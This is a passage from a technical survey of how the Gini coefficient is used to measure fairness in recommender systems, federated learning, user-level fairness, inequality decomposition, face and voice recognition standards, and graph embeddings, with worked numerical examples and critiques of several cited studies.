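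### What one reader sees

Exposure can also be unequal within a single person's feed. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a browser extension to record what Twitter showed to 463 volunteers and compared this with what the accounts they followed had posted. For each volunteer, they computed the Gini coefficient of tweets across those accounts.

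On average, the Gini rose from 0.72 for tweets that friends posted to 0.83 for tweets that Twitter displayed. The most active tenth of friends wrote more than half of the posted tweets, while the most displayed tenth accounted for more than 70% of the displayed ones. The Gini varied between volunteers, from 0.56 to 0.87 for posted tweets and from 0.59 to 0.99 for displayed ones. The volunteers chose to take part and all used Twitter on a desktop computer, so they do not represent Twitter users as a whole.

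The same audit found that Twitter favoured small accounts over big ones. Tweets from friends with fewer than 576 followers made up about twice as large a share of displayed tweets as of posted ones. For friends with more than 110,000 followers, the share of displayed tweets was about 10% smaller than the share of posted ones. Friends who rarely tweeted also gained share, and very active ones lost it. These findings are compatible with the higher Gini because the Gini doesn't depend on which friends are at the top, so a feed can concentrate on a few friends and still favour small accounts when choosing them.

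Chance can also raise the Gini. Suppose ten friends post ten tweets each, and a feed displays ten of the 100 tweets at random. The Gini of posted tweets is 0, but the Gini of displayed tweets averages about 0.46, because some friends get several places and others get none. Random selection would therefore probably have produced some of the rise that Bouchaud and colleagues found. Chance may also exaggerate the contrast between Twitter's in-network and out-of-network sources if the out-of-network sources supply far fewer impressions.

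The Gini under random ordering is a better benchmark than 0, which a Gini of exposure often can't reach. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* describes experiments that used this benchmark, in which people voted for stories shown in different orders. When the order was random, differences in votes reflected only how appealing the stories were. Ordering stories by recent activity produced a slightly higher Gini. Showing everyone the same fixed order raised it a lot. Ordering by popularity did too, because that order hardly changed after the first 50 voters.

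The Gini within a reader's feed can also differ from the Gini across the platform. If ten people follow the same ten authors and each feed shows only one author, a different one for each reader, then the Gini within every feed is 0.9. Across the platform, all ten authors get the same exposure, so the Gini is 0. Lazovich and colleagues measured inequality across the platform, while Bouchaud and colleagues measured it within each feed.

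### Does lower inequality help demographic groups?

The Gini coefficient and the gap between groups can change independently, as Ghosh and colleagues show with a small example. Six people have 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50 units of attention, which gives a Gini of 0.25. The first three belong to one group and the last three to another, so the groups average 20 and 46.7. If the first and last person swap their amounts, the Gini stays the same but both groups average 33.3. If instead the third person gives 10 units to the first and the last gives 5 to the fourth, the Gini falls to 0.21 but the gap between the groups doesn't change.

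Ghosh and colleagues used a data set linking Twitter accounts to US voter records, which gave the gender, race, age and political affiliation of about 174,600 people who had tweeted at least once a month in 2021. For each day of that year, they computed the Gini coefficient of likes and retweets per person and the share that went to the top 1% of people. They also computed each group's average and summarised the gaps between groups with two measures. The average-case measure is how far the groups' averages lie from their overall mean. The worst-case measure is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group average to the highest.

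On days when the Gini was higher, the gaps between groups tended to be larger. The rank correlation with the average-case measure, which would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together, was as high as 0.61 for groups defined by one attribute and 0.78 for groups defined by two, such as race and gender. The correlations with the worst-case measure were weaker, and political affiliation on its own showed no significant relationship.

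Viral tweets could explain much of this, including why some correlations are stronger than others. A tweet that gets an enormous number of likes raises that day's Gini and also pulls the average of its author's group away from the others, whichever group that is. One tweet can shift a small group's average a long way, and groups defined by two attributes are smaller. Unlike the worst-case measure, which is a ratio, the average-case measure is a raw number of likes and retweets, so it also grows with total engagement.

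Ghosh and colleagues recommend the Gini as a potentially useful proxy for average gaps between groups, but they stress that their results are correlational and call for A/B tests. These tests are necessary because the Gini varies from day to day mainly with what people post and like, whereas a company would try to lower it by changing the algorithm. Such a change might lower the Gini by moving attention only between members of the same group, as in the small example.

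Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) studied disparity between individuals separately from disparity between groups in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*. They simulated social networks of 2,000 people, with a minority making up between 10% and 50%, and ranked everyone with PageRank, which scores people by who links to them, and with Twitter's Who-to-Follow algorithm. In the paper, "inequality" is the Gini coefficient of the ranking scores. "Inequity" is the difference between the minority's share of the top ranks and its share of the network, averaged over many cut-offs.

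People in these networks might prefer to link to accounts that are popular, that belong to a particular group, or both. The next table shows the PageRank results.

| What people look for when they link | Gini of scores | Minority's share of the top ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | about 0.5 | In proportion |
| Group membership | 0.3 to 0.8 | Often too low or too high |
| Both | 0.7 to 0.9 | Often too low or too high |

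A preference for popular accounts makes a ranking unequal without harming the minority. The minority's representation at the top depends mostly on whom the majority links to. The minority is usually under-represented when majority members prefer each other and over-represented when they prefer the minority. In one illustration with five small networks, the Gini coefficient was about 0.5 in all five, although the minority ranged from over-represented to under-represented.

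Across all the simulated networks, inequality and inequity had a rank correlation of 0.41 for PageRank, and only 0.21 within the top ranks. A high Gini is therefore a reason to check for group disparities, but it is a weak indicator of their size and does not show which group they favour.

In some settings, the Gini cannot measure group disparity at all. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, asked three language models to pick ten posts from each of 100 sets of 100. Since exactly a tenth of the posts get picked, the Gini across posts is 0.9 whichever ones the models choose. But when the models saw only the text of the posts, authors aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rest, by 3.5 percentage points. Black authors wrote a smaller share, by 1.6 to 2.7 points depending on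 the model.

The disparities arose partly because the models favoured long posts and posts about news and social issues, which some groups write more often than others. Adding each author's demographic details to the models' input, alongside the text and engagement figures, changed the results little. Hiding group labels from a model therefore doesn't make its recommendations neutral, and an auditor who also lacks the labels can't detect the disparities between groups.

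Both studies of real posts relied on a sample of people whose demographics the researchers knew, from voter records in one case and a survey in the other. Companies could similarly compute the Gini for all users and measure group gaps among volunteers who share their demographics.

### A stand-in for group gaps in federated learning

*GLOCALFAIR* uses the Gini coefficient to influence how a model learns, not just as a warning sign. The server that combines the clients' copies of the model has no access to their data, so it can't check whether a copy treats groups differently. It uses the Gini of each copy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a stand-in.

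Each client trains its copy under limits on how far error rates may differ between groups. The server then sorts the copies into clusters with similar Ginis and averages the updates within each cluster. Finally, it multiplies each cluster's contribution by exp(−γḠ), where Ḡ is the cluster's average Gini and γ is 0.6 in the experiments, so clusters with a higher Gini count for less. The rationale is that the penalties for breaking the limits during training push some of a copy's weights much further than others.

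On face images, ordinary averaging produced a gap of 0.45 between men and women. The limits alone reduced it to 0.15, the clustering alone to 0.13, and both together to 0.09, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 79.2%. But clustering changes how much influence each client has, however the clusters are formed. A test with random clusters would show how much of the improvement comes from the Gini coefficient.

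The Gini coefficient of a model's weights need not follow gaps between groups. For example, a bank's model might use a weighted sum of two features, repayment history and years at the current address, where only the second differs between groups. If both weights are 1, the Gini is 0, but the model favours the group that moves house less often. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 raises the Gini to 0.5, the maximum for two values, even though the model now treats the groups alike.

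The Gini can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. In many neural networks, a unit multiplies its input by one weight, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by another weight. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output for every input as weights of 10 and 0.1, but the first pair has a Gini of 0 and the second has a Gini of 0.49. A dishonest client could use this to lower its Gini without changing its predictions. The paper's formula also divides by the mean of the weights, which is often close to zero in a neural network because weights can be negative.

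Computing the Gini coefficient on predictions instead of weights would avoid these technical problems, but it would still be a poor proxy for disparity between groups. Suppose two people in one group have scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and two in another have 0.4 and 0.6. Both groups average 0.5, and the Gini is 0.25. If a new model gives 0.4 to everyone in the first group and 0.6 to everyone in the second, the Gini falls to 0.10 while the gap between the group averages rises from 0 to 0.2.

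Equal accuracy across clients, which *FedGA* measures with the Gini coefficient, doesn't ensure fairness between groups either. In GLOCALFAIR's comparison on face images, a method called GIFAIR had the smallest difference in accuracy between the best and worst clients, at 7.7 percentage points, but it had a gap of 0.30 between men and women. GLOCALFAIR had a slightly larger difference between clients, at 9.5 points, and a much smaller gender gap.

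The clients already need group labels to apply the limits, so each could measure its own gap. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clients do this and report it to the server, which then gives less weight to clients with larger gaps. This measures the right quantity, but it reveals a little about each client's data and works only if clients report honestly. It is the better choice where clients can accept these drawbacks.

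### Comparing users with similar tastes

Some users have unusual tastes or have used a service only a few times, so even a good recommender will serve them less well. A Gini coefficient computed over users' benefits counts the gap between such a user and a typical one as fully as the gap between two users with identical histories.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a measure that takes this into account, called Pairwise User unFairness (PUF). For m users, it is

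PUF = 2/(m(m − 1)) · Σ sim(u, v) · |S(u) − S(v)|

The sum runs over every pair of users u and v. S is the quality of a user's recommendations, and sim is the similarity of two users' past choices, both on a scale from 0 to 1. PUF is the average difference in quality between two users, with more weight on similar pairs. If every similarity were 1, dividing PUF by twice the mean quality would give the Gini coefficient with the small-sample correction.

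For example, suppose two users receive service of quality 0.8 and two receive 0.4, so the Gini is 0.17. The users form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between users in different pairs. If both users in each pair receive the same quality, PUF is 0.03. If each pair has one well-served and one badly served user, PUF is 0.13. The Gini is the same in both cases, although only the second involves treating similar people very differently.

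An earlier measure, UF, has the opposite weakness because it reflects whether similar users get similar items, regardless of whether the users like those items. To test the two measures, Rampisela and colleagues artificially assigned high similarities either to the pairs of users with the smallest gaps in recommendation quality or to the pairs with the largest. PUF was close to 0 in the first case and rose to almost 0.2 in the second, while UF stayed at about 0.8 in both.

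In another experiment, they first gave users relevant items, then switched another 10% of users to irrelevant items at each step. The next table shows the formulas' results for an idealised version in which every list is either perfect or useless. The average difference is PUF with every similarity set to 1.

| Users with useless lists | Gini | Average difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
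| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The actual results followed the same pattern. Rampisela and colleagues consider the Gini's steady rise undesirable because it follows the fall in quality instead of the disparity between users, which is greatest when half of them have useless lists. They describe the Gini accurately, but their criticism is debatable. A system that works for only a tenth of its users seems less fair than one that fails a tenth, yet PUF and the standard deviation give both the same score.

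This disagreement affects which recommender looks fairest. The next table compares two of the seven recommenders tested on a set of shared videos. Quality is measured by NDCG, which is higher when recommendations are more relevant.

| Recommender | Average quality | Gini | Standard deviation | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-KNN | 0.009 | 0.973 | 0.054 | 0.0001 |
| NCL | 0.038 | 0.912 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |

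I-KNN is fairer than NCL by PUF and the standard deviation, largely because it recommends almost nothing useful to anyone. NCL is fairer by the Gini coefficient, largely because its average quality is higher. Across four data sets, the more effective recommenders tended to score as fairer by the Gini, and the less effective ones by the other two measures. None of these measures is safe to use without also considering average quality.

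PUF is also hard to interpret when users have little in common, because its values are then very small. A more serious problem is that it gives almost no weight to people who resemble nobody else. Rampisela and colleagues argue that dissimilar users can't expect similar treatment. But a newcomer, or someone with rare tastes, may have a similarity close to 0 with every other user, so a recommender could give that person nothing of interest while barely raising PUF. The Gini coefficient ignores similarity, so it would still count that person as badly served.

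## Inequality within and between groups

An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can ask how much of the inequality in benefits is between groups and how much is within them. The two call for different remedies. If women get lower benefits than men on average, something in the model may put women at a disadvantage. If the averages are equal but a few women get most of the benefit that goes to women, a remedy has to address the inequality among women, since there is no gap between the groups' averages to close.

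Subgroup decomposition splits an inequality index into a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The two parts always add up to the total for the generalised entropy indices, but often don't for the Gini coefficient.

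### Why the Gini leaves a remainder

If two people in group A have benefits of 0 and 2, and two people in group B have 1 each, the Gini coefficient of all four is 0.375. Both groups average 1, so the between-group part is 0. For the within-group part, the usual method multiplies each group's Gini by its share of the people and its share of the total benefit. Group A has a Gini of 0.5, half the people and half the benefit, so it contributes 0.125. Group B has a Gini of 0 and contributes nothing, so neither part accounts for the remaining 0.25.

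The two members of A differ by 2, which accounts for the 0.125. The remaining 0.25 comes from the four pairs across the groups, since each member of A differs by 1 from each member of B. The member of A is ahead in two of these pairs and behind in the other two, so the differences cancel out in the group averages, but the Gini includes all of them.

The between-group and within-group terms of the Gini coefficient leave a remainder only when the groups' benefits overlap. If group A has benefits of 1 and 2 and group B has 3 and 4, every member of B has a larger benefit than every member of A, so there is no remainder. The Gini coefficient is 0.25, the sum of 0.20 between the groups and 0.05 within them.

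Half the squared coefficient of variation, GE(2), splits exactly in both cases. For the benefits of 0 and 2 in A and 1 and 1 in B, it is 0.25. The between-group part is 0. Group A has an index of 0.5 and a weight of one half, so the within-group part is the whole 0.25. In general, if group g has n_g of the n people and an average benefit of μ_g, then

GE(α) = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α · GE_g(α) + Σ_g (n_g/n)[(μ_g/μ)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1))

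The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. Speicher and colleagues chose this family partly because the economist Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1980 that no other smooth, scale-invariant indices split this way.

Although the split is exact, the within-group part can change even when inequality inside every group stays the same, because the weights in the first sum depend on the group averages. If both members of B rise from 1 to 3, the within-group part of GE(2) falls from 0.25 to 0.06, although A's members still have 0 and 2 and B's members are still equal to each other. Only the mean log deviation, GE(0), avoids this, because its weights are the groups' shares of the population. However, it is infinite if anyone has a benefit of 0.

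### How economists read the remainder

Some economists dismiss the Gini's remainder as whatever number makes the sum come out right. Their main complaint is that it can make the total fall when inequality within a group rises. Suppose the benefits in group A change from 1, 8, 8 and 8 to 2, 6, 8 and 9, while those in group B stay at 4 and 4. A's average doesn't change, and its Gini rises from 0.21 to 0.23, but the Gini of all six people falls from 0.26 to 0.25. With a decomposable index, the total must rise if one group becomes more unequal by that index while the group averages and everything else stay the same.

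Others interpret the remainder as the effect of ordering people by group first. This ordering ranks people by their group's average benefit, then by their own benefit within each group. If the members of A come first, the benefits are in the order 0, 2, 1, 1. Applying the Gini's position weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 in that order gives 0.125, the sum of the between-group and within-group parts. Sorting everyone by their own benefit instead adds 0.25, which is the remainder.

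For fairness, the remainder is more useful as a measure of how much the groups overlap. It grows with every case in which someone from the group with the lower average is ahead of someone from the other group. If the gap between averages is large and the remainder is small, the groups barely overlap, and you can tell a lot about how well the model serves a person from their group. A large remainder means the groups are mixed together. The remainder doesn't measure the share of inequality that lies between groups, so an auditor who wants that share needs a decomposable index.

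The ten-person example shows both methods at work. Its three groups have two, four and four members.

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, total | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Between groups | 0.12 | 0 |
| Within groups | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Remainder | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GE(2), total | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Between groups | 0.025 | 0 |
| Within groups | 0.175 | 0.30 |

C2 makes six mistakes, compared with four for C1, and is more unequal overall by both indices. Someone who looked only at group averages would still choose C2, because all three groups have the same average benefit under it.

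### What Speicher and colleagues found

Speicher and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two public data sets. The Adult data set covers 44,434 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS data set, published by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 5,786 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will not commit a crime within two years. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier for accuracy, measured total inequality with GE(2), and split it by gender and race.

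As the share of COMPAS defendants that one classifier labelled high-risk varied, total inequality reached almost 0.6, but the between-group part of it never exceeded about 0.01.

The between-group part of GE(2) can be small even when the groups are treated quite differently. GE(2) squares the gaps, which shrinks small ones, and a classifier that is wrong about a third of people creates a lot of inequality among individuals however it treats groups. With two groups of equal size, a between-group part of 0.01 means that one group's average benefit is 14% above the overall mean and the other's is 14% below it, which most people would consider a serious disparity.

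The between-group share also depends on how finely the auditor divides people. Speicher and colleagues found that it grew as they combined gender, race and age into more groups, and they proved that subdividing groups can never lower it. When every person is a separate group, the share is 100%. A statement such as "2% of the unfairness is between groups" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the groups.

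The split is more informative when used to compare models on the same groups. On COMPAS, the three classifiers had similar accuracy (65% to 67%) and similar total inequality (0.134 to 0.151), but the random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a much smaller between-group share for some groupings, including gender. The cut-off with the highest accuracy also had one of the smallest between-group parts on Adult but not on COMPAS, so high accuracy does not reliably indicate a small gap between groups.

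### Closing the gap can increase the total

Their last experiment tested the effect of deliberately reducing the gap between groups. They used an existing training method that limits how far false negative rates may differ between White and non-White defendants, and tightened the limit in steps of 5% until it was as strict as possible. Inequality among White defendants rose almost continuously as the gap between groups shrank. Total inequality also rose as the limit tightened from 80% to 60% of its original value, and at some settings it was higher than with no limit.

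Total inequality rose, possibly because the method narrowed the gap partly by wrongly labelling more White defendants as high-risk. That would bring the group averages closer together but create new differences among White defendants. The experiment used one method, one pair of groups and only the COMPAS data, so it shows that closing a gap can increase total inequality but doesn't show how often this happens.

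Speicher and colleagues also prove a general result about two classifiers with the same accuracy, one with the lowest possible total inequality and the other with the smallest possible gap between groups. If their gaps differ, the second classifier must have more inequality within groups and more in total. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the first classifier already has the lowest possible total. The result is weaker than it may sound, because few designers start from the classifier with the lowest total inequality. A designer who starts from an ordinary classifier may be able to reduce inequality both within and between groups.

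A limit on total inequality also limits the gap between groups, since neither the within-group nor the between-group part can be negative. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022), a later theoretical paper, counts having a single number to check as an advantage of generalised entropy. But this limit protects groups only weakly at realistic values. For two groups of equal size, a total of 0.134, the lowest of the three COMPAS results, would still allow one group's average benefit to be 52% above the mean and the other's 52% below it. To guarantee that both averages are within 10% of the mean, the total would have to be at most 0.005.

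The same split works for exposure in recommendation lists. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) applies the generalised entropy index to the exposure of the people or companies that supply the items, and separates inequality between groups of suppliers from inequality within each group. It argues that the Gini alone does not show this split, or whether recommenders would rank differently under an index more sensitive to the top or the bottom of the distribution. Both criticisms are fair, and an auditor can address them by reporting GE(2) and either GE(0) or GE(1) alongside the Gini.

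### One error rate per group

Researchers who test face recognition usually avoid the remainder. They take one error rate for each demographic group and compute the Gini coefficient of those rates, so there are no individuals to compare within a group.

A face recognition system turns each photo into an embedding and computes a similarity score for two photos. If the score is above a threshold, the system declares a match. It can go wrong in two ways:

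- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it fails to match.

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The harm from each error depends on how the system is used. A false non-match may stop a traveller at an automatic passport gate, while a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. Howard and colleagues mention three wrongful arrests reported in the United States in the summer of 2020, all of Black men.

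When Howard and colleagues began their work, two research groups had recently proposed ways to summarise differences between demographic groups in false match and false non-match rates. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020), from the Swiss research institute Idiap, introduced the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which applies one threshold to everyone. Earlier studies had often compared groups as if each could have its own threshold, which the paper calls neither feasible nor ethical in practice. NIST proposed the Inequity Rate in 2021. Howard and colleagues then added a third measure, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). All three use a weight w, between 0 and 1, to set how much false matches count relative to false non-matches.

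| Measure | Formula | Fairest value |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 − [w × (highest − lowest FMR) + (1 − w) × (highest − lowest FNMR)] | 1 |
| Inequity Rate | (highest/lowest FMR)^w × (highest/lowest FNMR)^(1 − w) | 1 |
| GARBE | w × Gini of FMRs + (1 − w) × Gini of FNMRs | 0 |

GARBE uses the Gini coefficient with the small-sample correction and gives every group equal weight, regardless of size. The between-group part of Speicher and colleagues' index gives larger groups more weight. Equal weighting keeps a majority's results from obscuring those of a small minority, but weighting by size better reflects how many people a disparity affects, so the better choice depends on the question.

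A small example shows how the measures differ. Two groups have FNMRs of 2% and 4% throughout, and w is 0.5.

| FMRs of the two groups | Fairness Discrepancy Rate | Inequity Rate | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% and 0.005% | 0.990 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.001% and 0.05% | 0.990 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 0% and 0.05% | 0.990 | undefined | 0.67 |

In the second row, the worse-off group has ten times as many false matches as in the first. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate barely changes, because false matches are much rarer than false non-matches and the gap in false matches between groups adds almost nothing to the sum. The Inequity Rate changes greatly, but it divides by zero in the last row.

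### The test on 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues tested the measures on results that NIST published in 2019 for 126 algorithms. The results, based on police mugshots, gave both error rates for eight demographic groups. The researchers copied the rates by hand from NIST's charts.

When false matches and false non-matches were weighted equally, more than 95% of the algorithms had a Fairness Discrepancy Rate between 0.9 and 1. Differences in false matches typically contributed more than half of the measured unfairness only when their weight was at least 0.99. The Inequity Rate ranged from 2.4 to 26.4 with equal weights and reached 63.1 with other weights. GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. The median was 0.74 for its false-match part and 0.33 for its false non-match part, so both influenced the result.

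The researchers judged the measures by three criteria: both kinds of error should contribute in an intuitive way, the scale should have recognisable end points, and the measure should work when a group has no errors. Only GARBE met all three. The criteria are sensible, but the same people wrote them and designed GARBE. The criteria also concern how easy a number is to read, and a measure could meet all of them without tracking what makes a system unfair.

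GARBE computes one Gini coefficient for false match rates and another for false non-match rates, so it doesn't measure whether the same group suffers from both kinds of error. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (Chouchane, Busch and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems that recognise speakers by their voices. In one of them, Indian speakers had the highest false match rate of nine nationalities (2.31%) and the lowest false non-match rate (0.09%). German speakers had the highest false non-match rate (2.81%) and one of the lowest false match rates. GARBE could have been the same if one nationality had had the highest rates of both errors.

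Chouchane and colleagues repeated the comparison of the three measures and reached the same conclusion. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they could compute the Inequity Rate for only one of the five systems, because each of the others had no false matches for at least one nationality. GARBE ranged from 0.19 to 0.61.

The Gini coefficient can be computed here, but it isn't necessarily reliable. The test had 2,208 comparisons between different people for each nationality, so a false match rate of 0.1% means about two false matches per nationality. If the true rate were identical for all nine nationalities, chance alone would produce a corrected Gini of about 0.37. The median Gini for false matches was 0.55, and chance may account for much of it. The Inequity Rate was undefined, which at least made it clear that there was too little data.

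### Accuracy and fairness together

A system that never declares a match is useless, even though its error rates are the same for every group. (GARBE is undefined for such a system because the average false match rate is zero.) Howard and colleagues therefore recommend looking at accuracy and fairness together. For each of the 126 algorithms, they plotted the overall false non-match rate against GARBE, and they kept the nine that no other algorithm beat on both measures.

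The most accurate of the nine, from Didi Global, had a false non-match rate of about 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54. An algorithm from Intellifusion had a rate of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. A buyer choosing between them has to decide whether the lower GARBE is worth 16 more failed matches in every 10,000 attempts. The method can't settle that choice, but a buyer can use it to rule out the other 117 algorithms.

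Results for AI models that process both images and text show why the second axis is necessary. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine small open models how likely it was that two photos showed the same person. The next table gives some of their results on two sets of photos, RFW and IJB-C. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, and guessing would give 50%. The other two columns describe false match rates at that threshold.

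| Photos and groups | Model | Equal error rate | Highest minus lowest FMR | Gini of FMRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, ethnicity | FaceLLM-8B | 29.5% | 0.478 | 0.293 |
| RFW, ethnicity | Ovis1.5 | 49.2% | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| IJB-C, ethnicity | FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| IJB-C, ethnicity | Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 0.103 | 0.059 |
| IJB-C, gender | FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 0.001 | 0.004 |

On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini because it was practically guessing, and guesses are about equally bad for everyone. On IJB-C, Qwen2-VL-2B's ethnicity gap was five times as large as FaceLLM-8B's, but its Gini for ethnicity was lower because the gap was small relative to its high error rates. FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model on IJB-C and also had the lowest Gini for gender (last row), so a model can be both accurate and equal.

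At stricter thresholds, these Ginis are based on too little data, as in the speaker tests. At a false match rate of 0.1%, two of the models had a Gini of 0.75 for ethnicity, the maximum for four groups without the small-sample correction, which means only one group had any false matches. But three of the four groups had at most 800 comparisons each, too few to expect even one false match at that rate.

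### Merging groups

The choice of groups can change the Gini as much as the choice of algorithm. Howard and colleagues warn that a developer could cheat by merging groups. In their example, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, and the corrected Gini is 0.25. Merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, and the Gini falls to 0.

The example uses error counts, and the same merger has a different effect on a Gini computed from error rates. Suppose each group had 1,000 comparisons, so the rates are 0.5%, 0.5% and 1%. Merging the first two groups leaves rates of 0.5% and 1%, and the corrected Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Rates are therefore the better choice for computing a Gini across groups, because counts also reflect group size.

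Using rates doesn't prevent cheating, though. If three groups of equal size have rates of 0.5%, 0.75% and 1%, the corrected Gini is 0.22. Merging the best-served group with the worst-served one leaves two groups with the same rate, 0.75%, so the Gini falls to 0. This can easily happen unintentionally. A report that compares only men with women, for example, may combine young women, for whom a system works well, with older women, for whom it doesn't. The best protection is to publish the rates for the smallest groups that the data can support and let readers merge them.

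### What NIST reports

NIST compares false match rates across 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003. It compares false non-match rates across regions of birth only. The tables give the best and worst groups' rates and five summaries: the worst rate divided by the best rate, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean, the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, and the Gini coefficient.

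The next table shows four of these summaries for three invented sets of false match rates, in errors per 100,000 comparisons. The Gini is uncorrected.

| | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 0.01, 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst / best | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst / arithmetic mean | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Worst / geometric mean | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Gini | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The ratio of worst to best doesn't distinguish a system that fails one group from a system that favours one, but the other three measures do. From the second column to the third, the best-served group's errors fall by 99% and the other groups' errors stay the same. The ratio becomes a hundred times as large, while the Gini hardly changes.

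NIST considered this kind of problem in a 2022 draft report on how to summarise demographic differences. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST discussed how to avoid penalising an algorithm whose error rate is low for one group and close to zero for another. It adopted the three criteria of Howard and colleagues, added two more, and found no ideal measure. Its leading candidate was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean.

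Öztürk and colleagues explain that one group with a very low rate affects that measure less than it affects the ratio of worst to best, because the geometric mean draws on every group. With four groups, a hundredfold fall in one group's rate roughly triples the measure, as in the table. With NIST's 50 groups, the same fall would raise the measure by only about 10%. The measure is also easier to explain than a Gini, because a value of 5 means that the worst-served group has five times the typical error rate. Like the ratio it replaces, however, it has no upper limit and cannot be calculated if any group has no errors.

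In the 2022 results, the measure was between 1 and 2 for almost all algorithms' false non-matches, but it ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches. Biometric Update reports that the company Corsight claimed leadership in reducing bias with values of 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. A value of 20.63 means that its algorithm falsely matched people in the worst-served group about 20 times as often as is typical across groups.

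### What the international standard adopted

The standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, went through several drafts while researchers debated these measures. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) describes a draft that included both the worst rate divided by the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient. The drafters had not yet decided how to handle error rates of zero, and they had deprecated measures that, like GARBE, combine false matches and false non-matches into one number.

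The published version, ISO/IEC (2024), kept both options for comparing more than two groups. For two groups, it uses the difference or ratio of their error rates. Combined measures appear only in an informative annex, so the standard adopted the Gini coefficient of each error rate but did not make GARBE a main measure. Two of GARBE's creators, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, co-edited the standard, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*.

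The standard leaves the acceptable level of each measure to regulators and buyers. It requires testers to name the demographic variables in advance. They should not guess someone's group from the photo being tested, because a distorted image could then affect both the guess and the match. They also have to report the uncertainty of their results, which would show how few false matches there were in the voice and face tests above.

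Published Gini coefficients are not always comparable, even with a standard. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites ISO/IEC 19795-10 for a Gini coefficient with the small-sample correction. Öztürk and colleagues say they mainly use measures equivalent to those in the standard, but their formula leaves out this correction. ISO/IEC has listed the standard for revision since January 2025.

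## Applying the Gini to embeddings

Many models besides face recognition systems work from embeddings. A bank could use one embedding of each customer to set credit limits, detect fraud and choose which offers to send. If two similar customers have identical embeddings, the bank treats them identically in all three tasks. Some researchers therefore measure the inequality of embeddings instead of decisions, hoping that correcting the embeddings once will make every later prediction fairer.

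The Gini coefficient is difficult to apply to embeddings because it compares single amounts, while an embedding is a list of numbers. In *GRAPHGINI*, Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the coefficient to embeddings and designed a training method, GraphGini, around it. They tested the method on networks of up to 66,569 people.

### Graph neural networks

GraphGini works with graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. A graph neural network starts with a vector of each person's features, such as age or income. Each layer combines a person's vector with those of their neighbours, so after two layers it contains information about friends of friends. The vector from the last layer is the person's embedding, and a smaller network turns it into a prediction, such as the probability of default.

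Since neighbours influence each other's embeddings, two people with the same income and debts can get different predictions because they know different people.

### A Gini weighted by similarity

The similarity-weighted Gini of n embeddings is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ S[i,j] · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ / (2n Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖₁)

Here zᵢ is person i's embedding, and S[i,j] is the similarity of persons i and j, from 0 to 1, calculated without sensitive features such as gender. ‖·‖₁ is a vector's length, measured as the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, so (3, −1) has length 4. The numerator adds up the distances between all pairs of embeddings, giving more weight to similar pairs. The denominator uses the total length of the embeddings in place of the ordinary Gini's total income.

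This measure equals the ordinary Gini coefficient when each embedding is a single non-negative number and all similarities are 1. Negative benefits can push the ordinary Gini above 1, but negative coordinates don't have that effect here because the denominator doesn't depend on their signs.

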